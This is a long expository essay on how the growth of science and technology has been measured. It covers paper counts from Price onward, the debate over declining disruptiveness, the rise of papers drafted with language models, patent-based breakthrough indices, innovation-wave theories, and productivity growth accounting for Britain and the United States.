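The record of scientific papers is longer than that of computers and covers every field of science. Derek de Solla Price began counting papers after he arranged old volumes of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in chronological piles and saw that their heights rose like an exponential curve. His counts became standard evidence that science had grown exponentially for centuries, although Price expected the growth to end.

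Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, compared a broad field with a narrow one. The running total of papers in *Physics Abstracts*, which covered all of physics, grew almost exactly exponentially between the world wars. The number of papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then increased by a roughly constant number each year. Price suggested that a new field attracts researchers in proportion to the activity already there, while a field no longer at the research front keeps a constant workforce. Growth in single fields can therefore slow while science as a whole keeps growing, just as single engines reach their limits while the envelope curve across all engines keeps rising.

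Price later made a broader claim. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he wrote that the literature and workforce of science had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, and had grown almost a million-fold in nearly 300 years. Only the slow end of that range fits the total, because doubling every 10 years for 300 years would give a billion-fold rise. He also proposed a mechanism. The average paper received about one citation a year, and a new paper needed about 12 references, so

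growth rate = citations per existing paper per year / references per new paper = 1/12 ≈ 8%

This ratio does not explain why science grows. Every citation that one paper receives is a reference in another, so the ratio equals the growth rate whatever the cause of growth. If growth fell to 4% and new papers still had 12 references, the average paper would receive about one citation every two years, and the ratio would still equal the growth rate.

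### Why most scientists are alive now

Price's most famous remark, which opens his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), is that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. It follows from exponential growth and the length of a human life. If the number of new scientists doubles every d years, and each lives for L years after entering science, then

share alive = 1 − 2^(−L/d)

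If the number of scientists who have ever lived doubles every 15 years, and each lives 45 years after becoming a scientist, then 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, of them are alive now. Like Kenneth Boulding's remark about his own lifetime, Price's would have been equally true in 1800 if science was already growing at that rate. It would stop being true if the number of new scientists per year leveled off, because the share still alive would fall to about 68% after 45 years and about 40% after 90.

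A more recent estimate, from the Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, uses counts of doctorates and puts the doubling time since 1961 at about 18 years. At that rate, 87% of all scientists who ever lived are alive today if, as the institute assumes, scientists receive their doctorates at 27 and die at 80. However, most of the national data begin only in 1999, and the earlier figures for those countries are linear extrapolations.

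### One exponential or several

Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested Price's law on two measures, with very different results. They counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in Web of Science, a large database of scientific literature, and found growth of 3.0% a year, which doubles annual output in about 24 years. To reach further back, they sorted the 756 million references in those publications by the year of the cited work and fitted a series of joined exponential curves to the counts (segmented regression). The number of references per cited year grew by 0.45% a year up to 1753, 2.4% a year from then to 1926, and 8.1% a year from then to 2000.

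Those rising rates look superexponential, but citation habits exaggerate the recent ones. Scientists cite new work more than old work, so the number of references would increase towards the present even if output had been constant. If the literature grew 3% a year and each extra year of age made a paper about 5% less likely to be cited, references would grow about 8% a year. Bornmann and Mutz acknowledge this but also suspect that Web of Science covers only a small part of the literature. Changes in coverage can distort the direct count too. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study in which the number of articles in the database rose 34% from 2000 to 2008, but only 17% after the researchers adjusted for wider journal coverage.

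A later study, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), used publication counts from four databases, the longest of which starts in the seventeenth century. A single exponential fitted to all the data up to 2018 grows 4.1% a year and doubles every 17.3 years. A series of joined exponentials, each with its own growth rate, fitted much better. The table gives the main segments.

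| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Four or five joined exponentials fit the data far better than a single exponential or a logistic curve. They scored about −550 on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, compared with 2,019 for the single exponential and 2,206 for the logistic curve. In the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve fit slightly better than the single exponential, but joined exponentials again fit far better than either. Growth since 1815 has averaged about 4.8% a year, which gives some support to Schön's claim of two centuries of exponential growth. The growth rate has not risen steadily, however, since it was highest during the Industrial Revolution, one of the four periods.

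The dates and rates are less certain than those scores suggest. Only one of the databases reaches back before 1805, and Bornmann and colleagues filled the gaps in the others with statistical estimates. They also fitted their model to the cumulative number of papers, as Price had, and this total responds slowly to change. If annual output had been growing 5% a year and then stopped growing, the cumulative total would still be growing 3.3% a year a decade later. One unusual year also affects every later total, so the errors are not independent, although the model assumes they are.

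### The slowdown that Price expected

Price thought growth had to become logistic because money and people are limited. He warned that science could not grow another hundredfold without "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the sociologist Robert Merton and the information scientist Eugene Garfield stress that he cared more about this logistic pattern than about the exponential growth that preceded it.

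In his 1965 paper, Price wrote that he believed growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950 and would virtually break down between 1980 and 1995. He reasoned that the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, or 30 to 45 years, whatever the ceiling. Growth from 10% to 50% of the ceiling on a logistic curve takes roughly that long. But he expected developing countries to keep world science growing at its usual rate.

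The forecast for the world has held up better than the forecast for rich countries. The number of papers worldwide kept doubling every 14 years, within Price's original range. The number of new doctorates in the United States leveled off after 1971, but growth in China from the 1980s kept the world total rising exponentially, according to the Future of Life Institute. Bornmann and colleagues found that growth in Britain's cumulative number of papers slowed from 8.7% a year to 6.4% after 1983. The slowdown came at about the time Price expected, but it was hardly a breakdown, since the number was still growing faster than it had for most of the nineteenth century.

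Science has not yet grown enough to test Price's hundredfold limit. At 5.08% a year, the stock of papers grew about 15-fold between 1963 and 2018, and at the institute's rate the number of scientists grew about eightfold. Price was probably right that a ceiling exists, but like many people who fit S-curves, he placed the turning point close to his own time.

### What a count of papers measures

Price used the number of papers as a rough index of activity. He counted every paper equally, which he thought was safe as long as the proportion of good and bad papers stayed the same. Scientists can raise the count by splitting one study into several publications. Ziman (1984), in *Change*, accepted that the literature had grown about 5% a year for almost 300 years but thought that perhaps only a tiny fraction of it was interesting or new. Much of the rest was factual data on minor topics, recorded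 more precisely than before.

Growth in papers seems to have come mainly from growth in the number of scientists. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, cited by Bornmann and colleagues, followed more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. Recent scientists put their names on more papers but had more co-authors. When Fanelli and Larivière divided credit for each paper among its co-authors, output per scientist had not increased overall and had mostly fallen. For most of the record, a count of papers is therefore closer to a measure of effort than of discovery.

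Nicholas Rescher, who took up Henry Adams's law of acceleration, argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that discovery had grown much more slowly than effort. In simplified form, his law of logarithmic returns is

F = K ln Q

where Q is all the scientific work done so far, F is the number of first-rate results it has produced, and K is a constant. Each doubling of Q yields the same number of first-rate results. If Q grows exponentially, those results arrive at a steady rate, and their total grows linearly. Goudge (1981), in *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research*, quotes Rescher's description of this history as "a constant progress of science as a cognitive enterprise", despite the exponential growth of the work behind it.

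Rescher's reason was that nature becomes more expensive to explore. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) compared research to exploring ranges of temperature, pressure and field strength. Scientists cover the accessible ranges early and then need more powerful equipment to find anything new. Economists have found a similar decline in research productivity. Rescher's law also implies that first-rate results would become less frequent if scientific effort stopped growing. At 5% growth, Q doubles every 14 years. If annual effort then stayed constant, the next doubling would take 20 years, the one after it 40 and the one after that 80, each with the same number of first-rate results.

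The law depends heavily on the logarithm. If first-rate results instead rose with the square root of all results, 5% growth in papers would still produce exponential growth in first-rate work, at about 2.5%. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the law against the literature of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The evidence mostly supported it, but a square root fitted the early phases of both disciplines better, and returns fluctuated strongly over time. When he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or increasing. Whether science has diminishing returns therefore depends partly on which results count as first-rate. Lists of great discoveries may also make progress look linear, because their compilers have room for only a limited number of entries per century.

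Counting ideas avoids some of these judgments. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015), the information scientist Staša Milojević took equally large samples of thousands of articles and counted the different phrases in their titles. If one sample of 10,000 phrases contains 6,000 different ones and another contains 5,000, the first covers a wider range of ideas. Because the samples are the same size, publishing more papers on the same subjects does not raise the count. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) reports that in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the range of ideas grew more slowly than the literature. It also notes that the method weights every phrase equally, so a fashionable label counts as much as the name of a new particle.

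### The dispute over disruptive research

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk asked whether new papers still change the direction of research. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), which *Nature* published in 2023, they used the CD index, which runs from −1 for work that consolidates existing knowledge to 1 for work that disrupts it. If a paper is disruptive, later researchers tend to cite it without citing the older work it was built on, as *Small but not least changes* (2024) explains. In its simplest form,

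CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, j is the number that cite both it and its references, and k is the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 5, 2 and 3, the index is 0.3. Park, Leahey and Funk counted citations from the five years after publication.

The average index fell in every broad field. In the *Nature* version, the average for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. Most of that decline came before 1970, and the decline for patents seemed to level off between 2000 and 2005. The size of the decline is quite different in other collections of papers. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists one study in which the average fell from 0.09 in 1950 to 0.03 in 2016, and another in which a measure of disruptive potential fell from 0.40 to 0.15.

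Holst and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data produced the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k must be zero, and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Suppose 10% of old papers and 1% of new ones have this problem, and all other papers average 0.02. The overall average would fall from about 0.12 to 0.03, a drop of 75%, without any change in the research.

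Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains after allowing for works without references. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, adds that the critics' corrected models show statistically significant declines for both papers and patents. Missing references therefore probably do not explain the whole decline. But with millions of papers even a tiny decline is statistically significant, so the test does not show that the corrected decline is close to 90%.

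Longer reference lists can also lower the index. Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) found that the number of references per paper grows 1.8% a year, doubling in about 39 years. A paper with more references has more predecessors that others might cite, so k rises. In the earlier example, raising k from 3 to 13 halves the index from 0.3 to 0.15, even though researchers cite the paper itself exactly as before.

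Evidence that does not rely on citations is mixed. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the vocabulary of titles became less diverse over time, and that titles increasingly combined words that earlier titles had already combined. In a study of more than six million patents, the CD index declined steadily, but a measure of breakthroughs based on the patents' text rose and fell with the economy. The average paper has probably become somewhat less disruptive, but nobody has measured the decline well. Such a decline would not mean fewer breakthroughs in total, since the *Nature* version found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly constant while the literature grew. This is close to what Rescher's law predicts.

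### Papers written with language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made papers quicker to write. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tracked word frequencies across 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The estimated use of language models rose steadily, fastest in computer science, where it reached about 22%. A later analysis of 7.3 million articles from four large publishers, using a broader definition of use, found that the share of text influenced by language models rose from about 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025.

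Scientists who use these tools also publish more. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). After scientists began drafting with language models, their output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. The study was observational, and scientists who were about to write more may have been more likely to adopt the tools. It also found that complex writing used to accompany better papers but now accompanies worse ones, so readers can no longer use it as a quick sign of quality. The tools may also benefit research in some ways, since adopters cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent papers.

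Mathematics had shown relatively little use of language models up to 2024, but its output then jumped. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), submissions rose 33.6% in 2026, nearly six years' growth at the postwar rate for science as a whole. Single-author papers rose 54.7%, from 8,450 to 13,070, and the most prolific 1% of authors increased their share of output from 5.4% to 6.5%. More collaboration therefore cannot explain the surge. Some of the new papers may contain results that their authors could not have reached without a language model, but counting papers does not distinguish these from papers that were merely easier to write.

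These changes break the link between papers and scientists that had made the paper count a usable measure of effort for a century. They also undermine Price's condition that the mix of good and bad papers stay the same. Suppose over four years every scientist adopts a language model and ends up writing 50% more papers. Output that had been growing 5% a year would grow about 16% a year during the change and then return to 5%. A forecaster who fitted an exponential to those four years would find a doubling time of less than five years, even if the number of scientists and the pace of their discoveries had not changed.

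## Counts of patents and major inventions

Before granting a patent, an examiner checks that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. That should make patent counts harder to inflate than paper counts, but they still depend on much besides invention. If the law starts to cover computer programs, programmers who never applied for patents begin to do so. A lower fee makes minor improvements worth patenting. An office that hires more examiners can clear its backlog and grant more patents, even if inventors file no more applications than before. Firms also seek patents on small advances to keep competitors out.

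*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) describes the number of US patents per person as roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, lower until 1980, and then sharply higher. More than half of all the patents the United States had granted by the early 2010s dated from after 1980, though this does not establish that more than half of American invention took place in that period.

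A simple count also treats all patents as equally important. Researchers often correct for this by weighting each patent by its citations in later patents, but the US Patent Office did not record citations consistently until 1947. By 2018, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had 10 citations, while a patent issued in 2002 for a method of swinging on a swing had 11.

### New combinations of old technologies

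The U.S. patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses these codes, about 161,000 in all, to trace American invention from 1790 to 2010. A patent introduces a new combination if no earlier patent has exactly the same set of codes.

For the first 80 years, the running totals of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially. Some of this early growth came from inventors rushing to patent technologies that already existed. After about 1870, new codes became much rarer, while patents and new combinations kept growing together. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination, and that share hardly changed in two centuries.

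The slowdown in new codes may be exaggerated. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents that used the same technology, so the code dates from the first of those patents. The count omits recent technologies that examiners have not yet recognized.

Toffler was right that possible combinations are plentiful, since 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs. But new combinations only kept pace with patents, so finding useful combinations probably limited inventors more than the supply of possible ones did. Many recent combinations are also narrow, joining technologies from a single class. The share of such combinations fell from about half before 1930 to about 30% after the Second World War, then returned to about half as patenting surged.

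### Finding breakthroughs in the text of patents

Kelly and colleagues judged the importance of each patent from its wording. They assumed that a breakthrough differs from the patents before it and resembles those that follow. They applied this idea to more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010, in five steps:

1. They weighted each term in a patent by how often it appears there and how rare it was in earlier patents. The weight for rarity is ln(earlier patents / (1 + earlier patents containing the term)).
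2. They compared pairs of patents, giving a similarity of 0 to two patents with no words in common and 1 to two that use the same words in the same proportions.
3. For each patent, they added up its similarity to patents from the next ten years and divided this by its total similarity to patents from the previous five.
4. They subtracted the average score of all patents issued in the same year, to remove changes in language and in the quality of the scanned text.
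5. They called the top 10% of patents across the whole period breakthroughs, and divided the number in each year by the US population.

When comparing two patents, they weighted each term by how rare it was at the date of the older one. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". If 3 of the roughly 382,000 earlier patents contained it, its weight was 11.5. If 50,000 of 5 million patents contained it by 1990, its weight had fallen to 4.6. Using the later weight would hide much of Tesla's influence.

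The method does fairly well on about 250 historically important patents, which on average score higher than 74% of all patents. Ranked by citations, they score higher than only 54%. Subtracting yearly averages changes the figures to 78% for the method and 75% for citations, so the method's advantage lies mainly in comparing patents from different periods. The method also ranks some important patents far too low, including Morse code and pasteurization, which are in the bottom 20%.

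Breakthroughs cluster in three periods. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone and electric lighting. The second, from 1920 to 1935, was strongest in chemicals and plastics, and the third began in 1985 with computing, genetics and telecommunications. Poets&Quants (2019) reports that the researchers consider the current wave comparable to the earlier ones, which suggests that breakthroughs per person have no strong upward trend. The total may still have grown, because the US population rose more than fivefold between 1880 and 2000. At the same rate per person, there would be more than five times as many breakthroughs a year, which is growth of about 1.4% a year.

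The index cannot be used to tell whether invention accelerated, because the fourth step removes any steady rise in the importance of the average patent. If scores were spread equally widely around the average every year, a tenth of each year's patents would count as breakthroughs, and the index would follow the number of patents per person. The latest wave is particularly uncertain because when firms suddenly patent more in a field such as software, the field's earlier patents seem influential due to the many similar ones that follow.

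### Inventions per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that innovation had been declining for more than a century. He took 7,198 events since 1453 from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The bell-shaped curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873. He calculated from this curve that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

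The nineteenth-century peak depends on dividing by population. Huebner's curve falls from about 16 innovation events a year per billion people in 1873 to about 6 in 2000. Multiplying by population gives a rise from about 22 events a year to about 36. The total is more relevant to Schön's argument, because institutions have to cope with each invention regardless of population. The rate per person is closer to research productivity, but world population is a poor measure of research effort. Huebner noted that many people lived in poor, fast-growing countries that contributed little to new technology.

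He therefore also divided patents granted to US residents by the US population, and found a peak in 1916. Bailey (2005) replied in *Creative Accounting* that by 1999 the rate had recovered to 75% of its 1915 level. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that patent law changed greatly over the period. Huebner also argued that dividing by income per person would show an even steeper decline, because average income grew 9.6-fold in the twentieth century and population only 3.8-fold. The arithmetic is right, but people became richer partly because of innovation, so this measure would fall partly because innovation had succeeded.

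His own curves also give little support for a nearby limit. Before 1873, the accumulated level of technology on his curve grew about 0.7% a year, doubling roughly once a century. If that exponential growth had continued for the next 130 years, technology would have reached 90% of his supposed limit in 2004 instead of 85%, a level only about 6% higher.

The choice of list is probably a smaller problem. The Adam Smith Institute cites a comparison by Woodley that found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But different compilers may miss the same events, especially recent ones. A historian writing in 1950 would hardly have included Hedy Lamarr's communication system, for example. Huebner's list came out in 2004 and must have similar gaps for the 1980s and 1990s. The futurist John Smart, one of the critics in Arthur Magazine's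 *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), replied that innovation was fading from human view. If so, a list of events that people noticed would miss more of it over time.

Huebner thought his list exaggerated recent innovation because it included 37 separate events from space shuttle missions. Removing minor improvements would lower the recent rate, but adding inventions whose importance was not yet clear would raise it, and nobody knows which correction would be larger.

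### Milestones that crowd toward the present

Shorter lists that cover all of history give the opposite impression. Kurzweil used them as evidence of acceleration, with data from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis combined thirteen lists of turning points into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. The gaps between the milestones shrink rapidly toward the present.

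Modis later accused Kurzweil of overstating the evidence. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote that one of the original lists consisted of his own guesses and that he had supplied the dates for another. Kurzweil had also counted the average of thirteen lists as another independent source.

Even independent lists could share a bias, because people remember recent events in more detail. Modis's latest list counts the first cities and the invention of agriculture as one milestone but has three for the twentieth century. If a historian named one great event from about 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, each gap would be a tenth as long as the one before, and events would seem to accelerate toward the present. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have seen them accelerate toward 1900. Some of the apparent acceleration since the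 Stone Age is surely real, but the lists do not show how much is an effect of memory.

Modis drew a different forecast from the same milestones. He assumed that all were equally important, and that importance equals the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Therefore

added complexity = constant / years until the next milestone

In Modis's calculation, a gap of 50 years between milestones implies twice as much added complexity as a gap of 100. He then fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly gains of a logistic. Modis (2024) reports in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that the exponential implied new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic implied that the next ones would come in 2033 and 2078.

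He preferred the logistic partly because he believed that all natural growth eventually levels off and partly because the exponential overestimated the most recent complexity value, and so placed the next milestone too early. He also compared society to cream mixing into coffee, which is simplest to describe at the beginning and end and most complex in between. The comparison shows that complexity can fall, but gives no reason to expect it to fall now. In 2006 he had admitted that the data were too uncertain to take either fit seriously.

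In 2024, Modis cited the absence of any new milestone since the internet as further evidence. His *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a new list of 14 milestones in human history that ends with AI. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates the AI milestone to 2023, which is 10 years before the logistic forecast and 14 years after the exponential one, so the logistic forecast was slightly closer. He now expects the next milestone around 2050, and his formula implies another around 2085.

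This forecast depends heavily on what he counts. The gap between the internet, which he dates to 1995, and AI is 28 years. If he had included the smartphone in 2007, the gap after the internet would have been 12 years and the slowdown would have disappeared. Both of his fits also place the peak almost exactly at the end of the data, where Sandberg and colleagues found that the turning points of fitted S-curves tend to fall.

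### Waves of innovation

The German economist Gerhard Mensch proposed in 1975 that basic innovations, those that start new industries, come in waves. He thought firms keep exploiting existing technologies while business is good and take risks on new ones only in a depression. In *Society as a Learning System* (1980), Marchetti fitted logistic curves to Mensch's lists and extended the pattern to a fourth wave.

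| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Fourth wave (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of inventions | 1775 | 1833 | 1905 | 1968 |
| Midpoint of innovations | 1828 | 1880 | 1937 | 1992 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of innovations | 47 | 33 | 23 | 16 |

The waves of innovation are about 55 years apart, and each is faster than the last. Marchetti predicted that the fourth would start in 1984 and produce about 100 new industries by 2000.

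The close fit of his curves is weak evidence for waves. The running total of innovations spaced evenly through a period would also look nearly logistic between 10% and 90%, with a correlation above 0.99 on the scale he used. The boundaries between waves were also flexible, since the first wave includes the deep-sea cable of 1866 and the second includes an innovation from 1846.

The breakthrough patents that Kelly and colleagues found offer some support for Marchetti's account, since the last two waves of these patents began in 1920 and 1985. But patents record inventions, and the patent index shows no wave around 1905 or 1968, where Marchetti centered his waves of invention.

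Random events also form clusters. If basic innovations arrived independently at an average of five per decade, about one decade in eight would have two or fewer, and about as many would have eight or more. In *Long Waves*, Silverberg (2003) objects that several studies did not account for this. They used tests unsuited to counts of rare events, or periods chosen to match waves the researchers already expected. Mensch's data came partly from a collection of inventions that its compilers had not intended as a representative sample.

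Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, used a model designed for such counts and found support only for the weakest form of clustering, in which the numbers vary more from year to year than they would if the events were independent. They found no regular period and no sign that one cluster triggers another. These findings fit poorly with Ayres's (1989) argument in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves* that breakthroughs cluster because they depend on one another. He gives convincing historical examples of such dependence, but it need not produce regular waves. James Watt's steam engine, for instance, needed John Wilkinson's machine for boring accurate cylinders.

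In *Cycles in basic innovations*, De Groot and Franses (2005) found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years in data from 1764 to 1976. The 61-year cycle could repeat only about three and a half times in that period, and a model with five cycles can fit many irregular series.

Using the same data, Silverberg roughly estimated that the rate at which basic innovations arrived rose by 0.5% to 1% a year, although later tests suggested that this growth rate changed over time. At that pace, basic innovations would become about three to seven times as frequent over two centuries. The scientific literature has grown by almost 5% a year since 1815, which would multiply it more than 10,000-fold in the same time.

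## Productivity and economic growth

Counts of patents and milestones do not measure how much each invention mattered. Economists instead ask how much more an economy produces from the same labor and capital, which avoids judging inventions one by one. Their usual measure, total factor productivity (TFP), has grown less steadily and much more slowly than the performance of most machines.

### How economists calculate productivity

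Most historical studies assume that an economy's output follows the equation

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and A is TFP. The exponent α is usually capital's share of national income, often between a quarter and 40%. Dividing by hours and taking growth rates gives

TFP growth = growth of output per hour − α × growth of capital per hour

*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) applies this formula to Britain from 1700 to 2016. Between 1950 and 1973, output per hour grew 3.74% a year and capital per hour grew 4.74%. With α at 0.275, extra capital accounts for 1.30 percentage points of the growth in output per hour, and TFP growth accounts for the remaining 2.44.

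Because TFP is whatever remains, it includes much besides technology. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) lists economies of scale, better competition policy, newly discovered resources and measurement error among its possible components. After the Second World War, Italian workers moved from farms to more productive industries, which added an estimated 1.4 percentage points a year to growth without requiring any invention. TFP can also include the effects of better education. When Crafts counted better-educated workers as additional labor, the estimate of British TFP growth from 1873 to 1913 fell from 0.68% a year to 0.10%.

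Total factor productivity (TFP) is calculated as a residual, so errors in measuring output carry over into it. Estimates from the early 1980s put British TFP growth at 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830, at the height of the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians later found that the underlying output figures relied on an unsuitable price index, and they now estimate growth of about 0.2% a year.

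TFP also leaves out part of what technology contributes. If an office buys faster computers, growth accountants record more capital and count only the efficiency gains in making the computers as TFP. By Crafts and Woltjer's figures, information technology added 1.50 points a year to the growth of American output per hour between 1995 and 2004, of which 0.78 came through capital. Steam power added only 0.014 points a year in Britain before 1830, because there were few engines and they burned a lot of coal. It added about 0.3 points a year from then until 1910, so anyone judging steam by the productivity statistics of 1830 would have underestimated its later effect.

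### British and American growth since 1800

Income per person is easier to measure than TFP. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated the following yearly growth rates, after inflation.

| Period | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 1973–1998 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The productivity record is less even. In the next table, the British figures come from Crafts and the American figures from Crafts and Woltjer. None are adjusted for education.

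| Country and period | Output per hour, yearly growth | TFP, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| Britain, 1830–1856 | 1.11% | 0.46% |
| Britain, 1856–1873 | 2.06% | 1.34% |
| Britain, 1873–1913 | 1.06% | 0.68% |
| Britain, 1924–1937 | 0.70% | 0.90% |
| Britain, 1950–1973 | 3.74% | 2.44% |
| Britain, 1973–1995 | 2.18% | 1.27% |
| Britain, 1995–2007 | 2.08% | 1.21% |
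| Britain, 2007–2016 | 0.07% | −0.29% |
| United States, 1890–1913 | 1.62% | 1.05% |
| United States, 1913–1950 | 3.30% | 2.69% |
| United States, 1950–1974 | 2.71% | 2.08% |
| United States, 1974–1990 | 1.31% | 0.92% |

Crafts cites an estimate that American total factor productivity grew 0.4% a year between 1855 and 1890. British productivity growth peaked twice, about a century apart, and its slowdown after 2007 is unprecedented in the record. At the end of 2018, British output per hour was only 2.0% above its level at the end of 2007. It would have been 22.3% higher if it had followed its earlier trend.

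### Steady growth near 2% a year

Maddison estimates that American income per person grew by an average of 1.9% a year from 1870 to 1998. On a logarithmic plot, the series stays close to a straight line except during the Great Depression and the Second World War. Many economists therefore treat growth of about 2% a year as normal for the richest economies, which must advance technology themselves because there are few better methods for them to copy.

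Robert Solow, who founded modern growth theory, gave this view its standard form in the 1950s. In a study of American data from 1909 to 1949, he found that the yearly percentage growth in TFP fluctuated around a constant average, although he noticed faster growth after about 1930. Jones and colleagues later applied their statistical comparison to the same four decades and found little evidence to favor exponential growth over linear growth, or the reverse. They consider Solow's choice reasonable given what was known then.

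Steady income growth can also hide slower productivity growth. American output per hour grew only 1.3% a year from 1974 to 1990, but income per person kept growing at about 2% over roughly the same period because a larger share of the population went to work. That share cannot rise forever. The 2% figure therefore describes growth in American incomes better than it describes technological progress.

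### A peak in the mid-twentieth century

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century after 1870 was exceptional. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed daily life, and most of those changes could happen only once. Gordon thought computers had affected a narrower part of life and produced only a brief revival in productivity growth, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

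The table supports the timing, with American TFP growth highest between 1913 and 1950. Banque de France (2015) likewise found one large wave of American productivity growth, linked to electricity and engines, and a smaller, shorter one linked to information technology. The euro area, Britain and Japan benefited from the first wave only after the Second World War. *Long-run TFP Growth* (Cette, Fernald and Mojon, 2020) adjusted for the quality of labor and capital but still could not explain most of the recent slowdown.

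The growth accounts give less support to Gordon's emphasis on a few great inventions. According to Crafts and Woltjer, electricity added at most 0.37 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth in the 1920s, even counting the gains from factories redesigned around electric motors. Industries outside the most modern sectors produced 62% of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Information technology contributed more at its height than electricity did, but overall growth was lower because the rest of the economy was improving more slowly. A forecaster who knew only which invention was coming could easily have predicted the wrong decade for peak growth.

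### Philippon's straight line

Thomas Philippon thought the American productivity slowdown was an illusion caused by expecting exponential growth. *Additive Growth* (2022) sets American total factor productivity at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That gain amounts to 2.45% growth in the first year but about 0.9% by 2019, because it is added to a larger total each year.

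The linear model did better than the exponential model in Philippon's single forecast from 1983. He also made repeated forecasts from 1900 onwards, each using only earlier data and giving more weight to recent years. For the United States, the exponential model's typical error was 24% larger than the linear model's over ten years and 44% larger over twenty. The linear model did better in all 23 countries in his main sample. The difference is largest where growth was fastest, as in Taiwan, because an exponential model predicts that a boom will be followed by an even bigger one.

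When TFP grows linearly, income grows faster than linearly because higher productivity makes further investment worthwhile. Income per worker rises roughly with TFP to the power 1/(1 − α), or 1.43 when α is 0.3, so doubling TFP multiplies income by about 2.7. In Philippon's model, yearly gains in income keep getting larger while the growth rate slowly falls toward zero. Holding population constant, he calculated that American output in 2060 would be 1.59 times its 2020 level if TFP grew linearly and about twice its 2020 level if TFP grew exponentially.

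The shape of productivity growth also depends on the choice of unit. Economists can define technology as multiplying labor alone or labor and capital together, and a series that is linear under one definition curves under the other. Philippon found two versions that were close to linear in American data. In one, technology multiplies both inputs and includes the effects of education. In the other, technology multiplies labor alone, and education is counted separately. His claim is therefore about particular measures of productivity, and the data do not show that knowledge itself accumulates in equal steps.

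### Breaks in the line

A single straight line cannot describe the whole record, because a line fitted to the postwar years reaches zero in about 1906 when extended backwards. Philippon therefore allowed the yearly gain to jump when a technology with very wide uses, such as electricity, spread through the economy. He found one such jump in the United States, around 1930. In Britain, where he had to estimate TFP from income per person, he found jumps around 1650 and 1830, and the yearly gain roughly quadrupled at the second.

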